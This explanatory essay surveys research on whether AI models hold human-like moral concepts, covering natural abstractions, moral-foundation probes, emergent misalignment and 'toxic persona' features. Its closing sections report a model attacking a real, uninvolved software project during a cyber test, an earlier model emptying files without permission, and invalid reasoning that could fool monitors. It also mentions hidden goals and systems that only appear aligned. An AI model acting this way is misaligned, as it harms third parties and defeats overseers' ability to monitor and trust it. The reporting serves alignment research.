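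A network's dimension may seem to match a human one but cover the wrong cases. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues found an animal dimension in their classifier that correlated strongly with the human one, but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. Increasing its weight would make the classifier's judgments more human-like on average but also amplify these errors. Similarly, a nurse's judgments could be used to strengthen the insurer's concept of injury, but they couldn't bring untreated bruises back into that concept if the network no longer distinguished them from healthy skin.

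## Whether the concepts that human values refer to appear

Most comparisons of representations used pictures of objects and scenes, which rarely show whether someone consented or told the truth. High agreement between vision models is therefore weak evidence that models share concepts of consent or honesty. Comparisons of language models are a better test, because people often write about both.

Some concepts, such as person, pain and promise, are inputs to human values. A conception of the good also determines how much each input matters and what to do when inputs conflict. Suppose a surgeon keeps a promise not to tell a patient's family about a diagnosis, and a nurse thinks the family's distress should come first. They may agree about what a promise is and who is in distress, and still disagree about what is right.

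Different systems are more likely to share the concepts that moral judgments draw on, such as pain and promises, than a single conception of the good. Anything that predicts people's behavior has to keep track of pain and promises, because people in pain ask for medicine and people who have made promises usually keep them. Many tasks depend on these concepts, and the multitask experiments found the most convergence under that condition. There is no similar pressure toward a single conception of the good, because text records the conflicting judgments of surgeons, monks and swindlers, and a model that predicts text well has to reproduce all of them. Kulveit's doubts about convergence concern goodness, so they apply less to pain.

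Among the concepts that human values refer to, pain affects behavior in every society, but the boundaries of consent vary with law and custom. Yudkowsky's distinction also applies here, since he expects the least overlap in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* describes how an AI might come to act on human values without any special alignment method. Wentworth first observes that good predictions alone don't make a concept easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain everything about that person's values, but nothing in it would be labeled "values". Neural networks seem to make concepts easier to find. Many represent "tree" by a single neuron or direction, although nobody trained them to do so.

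Wentworth explains this by natural abstraction. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and human values to be part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". He estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would form a simple representation of human values. He has since said he is confident mainly that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, and less sure that the values themselves are.

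The second step is to make the system act on that representation. Developers usually train it on human feedback, which is at best a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hopes that a system that already has a concept of human values will use it to predict the feedback, because that is easier than modeling how the feedback is produced. For this to work, the feedback has to be accurate enough to favor human values over unrelated goals, but too noisy for the system to work out what produces it. He warns that there may be no amount of noise that satisfies both requirements.

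Suppose raters judge a hospital assistant's decisions and make random mistakes 10% of the time. In 2% of cases, a decision harms a patient in a way the raters can't see, so they approve of it unless they make a mistake. The rule "avoid harm" then predicts 88.4% of the ratings, and the rule "avoid what looks harmful" predicts 90%. With 100 ratings, the two rules predict different ratings in only about two cases, so a system that already has a simple concept of harm might keep using it. With 100,000 ratings, they differ in about 2,000 cases, and the second rule predicts about 1,800 of those correctly, so more feedback of the same kind favors the second rule.

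Wentworth, a leading advocate of natural abstractions, saw most of the risk in what happens after the concept has formed. He put the chance of success at this second step at 10% to 20%, even if the first succeeds, and the chance for the whole path at about 10%. His main worry was that developers would try many training methods and keep systems that only appear to do what people want. One reader was more worried that a system would develop a goal of its own and hide it until it was powerful enough to act. Both problems can occur even in a system that represents human values well.

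### Valuing what people can't see

*The Pointers Problem*, another essay by Wentworth, explains why approval is a poor substitute. An AI might try to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If a genocide is taking place in one world but the pictures don't show it, the person may rank that world as highly as one without a genocide, even though they would much prefer the latter. People's values are about the world as they understand it, including its hidden parts, and not about the pictures.

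Human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. *the pointers problem distilled*, a summary of the argument, points out that these include things nobody can observe directly, such as another person's experience of happiness. An AI trained only on people's rankings would optimize people's estimates of their values, so it would treat unseen suffering as acceptable.

To avoid this, developers have to find the variable in the AI's model that corresponds to the one in the person's model. Convergence would help, because without a shared concept there may be nothing to find. But developers would still have to identify the right variable and train the AI to act on it. If they use a probe trained on nurses' labels, and the nurses label only the harm they notice, the probe may learn the concept of noticeable harm rather than harm itself.

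### Moral concepts in language models

Researchers who look for moral concepts in language models often use moral foundations theory, which comes from psychology. It groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. The theory covers harm and fairness directly but has no separate category for honesty or consent.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and their post-trained versions, from four model families and both Western and Chinese developers. For each moral foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios and computed a direction from the difference in average representation between those scenarios and others. They then tested the directions on human-labeled Reddit posts, checking, for example, whether posts labeled "care" scored higher on the care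 direction than posts without that label.

All five directions worked to some extent in all seven base models. The separation between the two groups of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post about the foundation scores higher than a comparison post about 55% of the time at the low end and 69% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from the layer with the largest separation, so they are somewhat optimistic. Moral categories can therefore be read to some extent from all the base models, but single directions distinguish everyday examples only roughly.

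Post-training changed this structure differently across models, strengthening care in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B but weakening all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral concepts that the models had already learned from text. They also found that adding a foundation's direction to a model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire steadily toward that foundation in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is evidence that the models use these directions, though only for answering questions about morality.

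*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether models represent the moral foundations separately or only detect that a text is about morality. The study fitted six probes to small open models from the research institute Ai2. Each probe had to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences with a similar topic and structure. The cosines between the probe directions would be near 1 if the models had a single detector for morality, and near 0 if the foundations were unrelated.

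| Six probe directions for | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 0.26 |
| Properties such as tense, topic and sentiment, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| Similar nonmoral properties, all compared with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The moral directions are distinct, about 75 degrees apart on average, but they share something that the matched nonmoral directions lack. The matching matters because reusing the same neutral sentences makes even unrelated properties look similar, as the last row shows. What the moral directions share may be emotional rather than specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotional, and the study did not compare them with equally emotional sentences that have no moral content.

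The structure formed early in training. In a model with random weights, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.34 and the probes were 97% accurate. Next-token prediction was the only objective, so a model can learn to distinguish moral categories without any reward for moral judgment.

It is less clear that the model relates these categories to one another as people do. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. But six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would arise by chance 10% of the time.

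The study also fitted probes to 15 kinds of dilemma, such as a nurse who breaks hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The two relevant foundations explained only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. The model may represent the conflict as more than a mixture of the two foundations, which are care and authority in the nurse's case. Noise could also account for part of the unexplained 88%, because each probe fitted more than 2,000 parameters to only about 16 pairs of sentences.

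Neither study tested whether the boundary of a moral concept falls in the same place in two models. Obvious cases, such as cruelty to a child, are easy to separate from neutral text. Harder cases would include a patient who consents while in severe pain, or a doctor who tells the truth in words the patient can't understand.

Even a single model may not apply the same values in every language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models a moral questionnaire in several languages. Care scored fairly high in most of them, but scores for the other moral foundations varied. In English, loyalty and authority scored lower than care. In Hindi, sanctity stood out, and in Chinese, all five foundations scored high. This fits the distinction between inputs and a whole conception of the good, because the models might have the same concept of loyalty in every language but weight it differently. However,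 questionnaire answers can't show whether the underlying representations are the same.

### Whether human-like representations help a system learn values

If a system's representations resemble people's, it should need less feedback to learn what they value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with agents that choose actions and receive human ratings as rewards. Each agent estimates the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. If two earlier actions received the ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, the estimate in the simplest case is

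$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+d}$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the new action to each of the earlier ones and $d$ is the similarity of the earlier two to each other.

Suppose an agent received ratings of −2 each for reading a patient's letters and photographing a patient without asking. It now considers examining a patient without asking. If people consider this quite similar to the first two actions ($c = 0.8$, $d = 0.6$), an agent that judges similarity as they do estimates a rating of −2 and avoids it. An agent that sees little connection ($c = 0.2$) estimates −0.5 and is more likely to try it. Such an agent would have to violate consent in many separate ways to learn that people object to all of them.

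For the experiment with human data, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and collected ratings of how moral each one is. They also collected people's judgments of how similar the actions are, and obtained similarities between the same actions from 20 language and embedding models. The agents learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

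Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and took fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the new actions. The agents differed only in the similarities they received, so a better model could help its agent only through those similarities. Results were similar for average ratings on other values, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. In a control experiment where the agents had to predict the length of each description, human-like similarities did not work best.

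This is good evidence that representations affect how safely a system can learn values from limited feedback. But Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)", and the experiment favored such representations. The actions all came from one set of examples about justice, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. Because the ratings were the values the agents had to learn, the experiment did not test the pointers problem, in which the ratings miss some of the harm.

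### Emergent misalignment

Training language models to misbehave has produced striking evidence that they have general moral concepts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training models on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example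 answer, Wang and colleagues take the reinforcement learning result as a sign that training drew on a representation the model already had.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activity on pre-training text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on incorrect answers and tested which ones could control the behavior. The feature that controlled it most strongly activated on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features activated on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

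Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from text, and that fine-tuning strengthens those that make the training answers more likely. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model gives a 98.9% probability to a careful expert as the source of an answer, 1% to a villain and 0.1% to a decent person who is wrong only about cars. The expert gives a bad answer about cars 1% of the time, and the other two do so 50% of the time. After three bad answers, the villain has a probability of about 91% and the decent person about 9%. Both explain the answers equally well, but the villain was ten times as probable at the start. The example shows how training on bad answers about cars can make a model behave badly on other subjects too, although fine-tuning a neural network is not literally this calculation.

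In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. To look for their origin, they searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, often from fan sites and opinion blogs. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so these documents show only what kind of text could have formed the features.

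Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from them produced it in up to 10.8% of responses. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned about the villain in its initial training, and that the question-and-answer examples train it to respond as that character when it acts as an assistant.

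### A concept of bad conduct or a cast of characters

A single general concept of bad conduct would explain why training a model on faulty code or on bad medical advice leads to similar misbehavior. It would also explain why a model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

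The details are more consistent with several related concepts than with a single one. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. The directions of the ten strongest features were more similar than those of random features but far from identical, much like the directions Reblitz-Richardson found for the moral foundations. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, the three strongest features produced dreams of world domination, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilization. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with faulty code and found the largest increase on a test of deception. This makes sense if the model had learned to hide flaws, which is narrower than learning to be bad.

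Villains are also poor examples of where bad conduct begins, because stories about them contain plenty of cruelty and ambition but fewer well-meaning doctors who forget to ask for consent. A feature that responds to villains could miss such cases. The persona features are therefore good evidence that models learn from text which kinds of bad conduct tend to occur together, but weak evidence that a model's concept of wrongdoing covers the same cases as a person's.

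The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove almost all of the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models could switch between aligned and misaligned behavior, and that internal changes during training didn't reliably indicate which way a model was moving. It suggests that properties of the datasets, such as answer length, may explain part of the effect. These findings weaken the case that fine-tuning produces one lasting internal change, though the experiments that strengthen or weaken single features are harder to explain this way.

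Becoming misaligned does not seem to erase a model's concept of honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 41%. Steering the model with an honesty direction computed before the fine-tuning raised its honesty score to between 75% and 79%, above the original level, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned. The old direction still worked, so the fine-tuning had mainly changed the model's default behavior. Restoring honesty removed only about half of the other misbehavior, which is further evidence against a single concept of good and bad conduct.

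### Judging harm and acting on the judgment

A model's conduct can differ greatly from its judgments, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows. In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

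Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this false belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either had the model continue its task in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

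With about four additions, the model correctly said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. With all 16, it still attacked in every run where it continued the task. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction changed the model's behavior far more than the information about harm did.

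Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model rarely attacked, possibly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test.

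These results don't show whether the model represented the harm while attacking. A direct question may activate a concept that stays inactive during a long technical task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning included possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

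*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a Transformer news article about an earlier Anthropic model, describes a test in which a user asked the model to delete files but forgot to provide a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead. As it did this, an internal representation that Anthropic associates with guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active, but the model went ahead anyway. The stakes were low and the behavior appeared only in early versions, but this is close to a direct example of a concept that can be read from a model's representations but that the model doesn't use to guide its behavior.

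The models' reasoning in the AISI experiments also erred consistently toward concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported that conclusion. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also write. Such arguments could mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents, which found that the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified it.
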